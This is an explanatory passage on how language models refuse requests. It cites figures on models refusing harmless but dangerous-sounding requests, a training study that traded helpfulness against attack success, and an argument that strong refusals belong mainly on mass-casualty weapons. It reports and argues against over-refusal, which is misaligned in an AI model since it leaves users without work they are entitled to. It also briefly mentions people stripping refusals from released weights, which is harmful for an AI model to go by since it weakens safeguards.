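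An average refusal rate can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests from particular users. In the test, the repaired Llama model refused 66.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. If 2% of the harmless requests to a general assistant sound dangerous, a model with that refusal rate would refuse about 1.3% of all harmless requests, which most users would hardly notice. If 40% of a security team's harmless requests sound dangerous, the overall figure would be about 27%, and the team would stop using the model.

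But stronger refusals don't always reduce helpfulness this much. Coalson and Hong varied the weight given to harmless examples when training Gemma2-2B. At the highest weight, the model complied with 94.5% of harmless requests, up from 40.8% with no weight, while the success rate of the four strongest attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Preventing those few extra attacks isn't worth refusing so many harmless requests, except perhaps on the most dangerous topics.

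Hosts can also set different limits for different users. A security company can give its staff a more permissive model behind a login, while a homework helper for children keeps strict filters. A service for novelists could allow scenes about fraud and violence but check answers for working instructions on weapons. A developer releasing weights has a harder task because it must choose one set of refusals for everyone. If those refusals are badly chosen, people with the skill to remove them can do so for good or bad purposes, but a screenwriter who only has a chat box cannot.

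There is a case for training open-weight models to refuse strongly on a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons that could kill many people, and more lightly elsewhere. A scammer gains little from a film scene that a writer could have produced without help, so refusing to write it protects hardly anyone.
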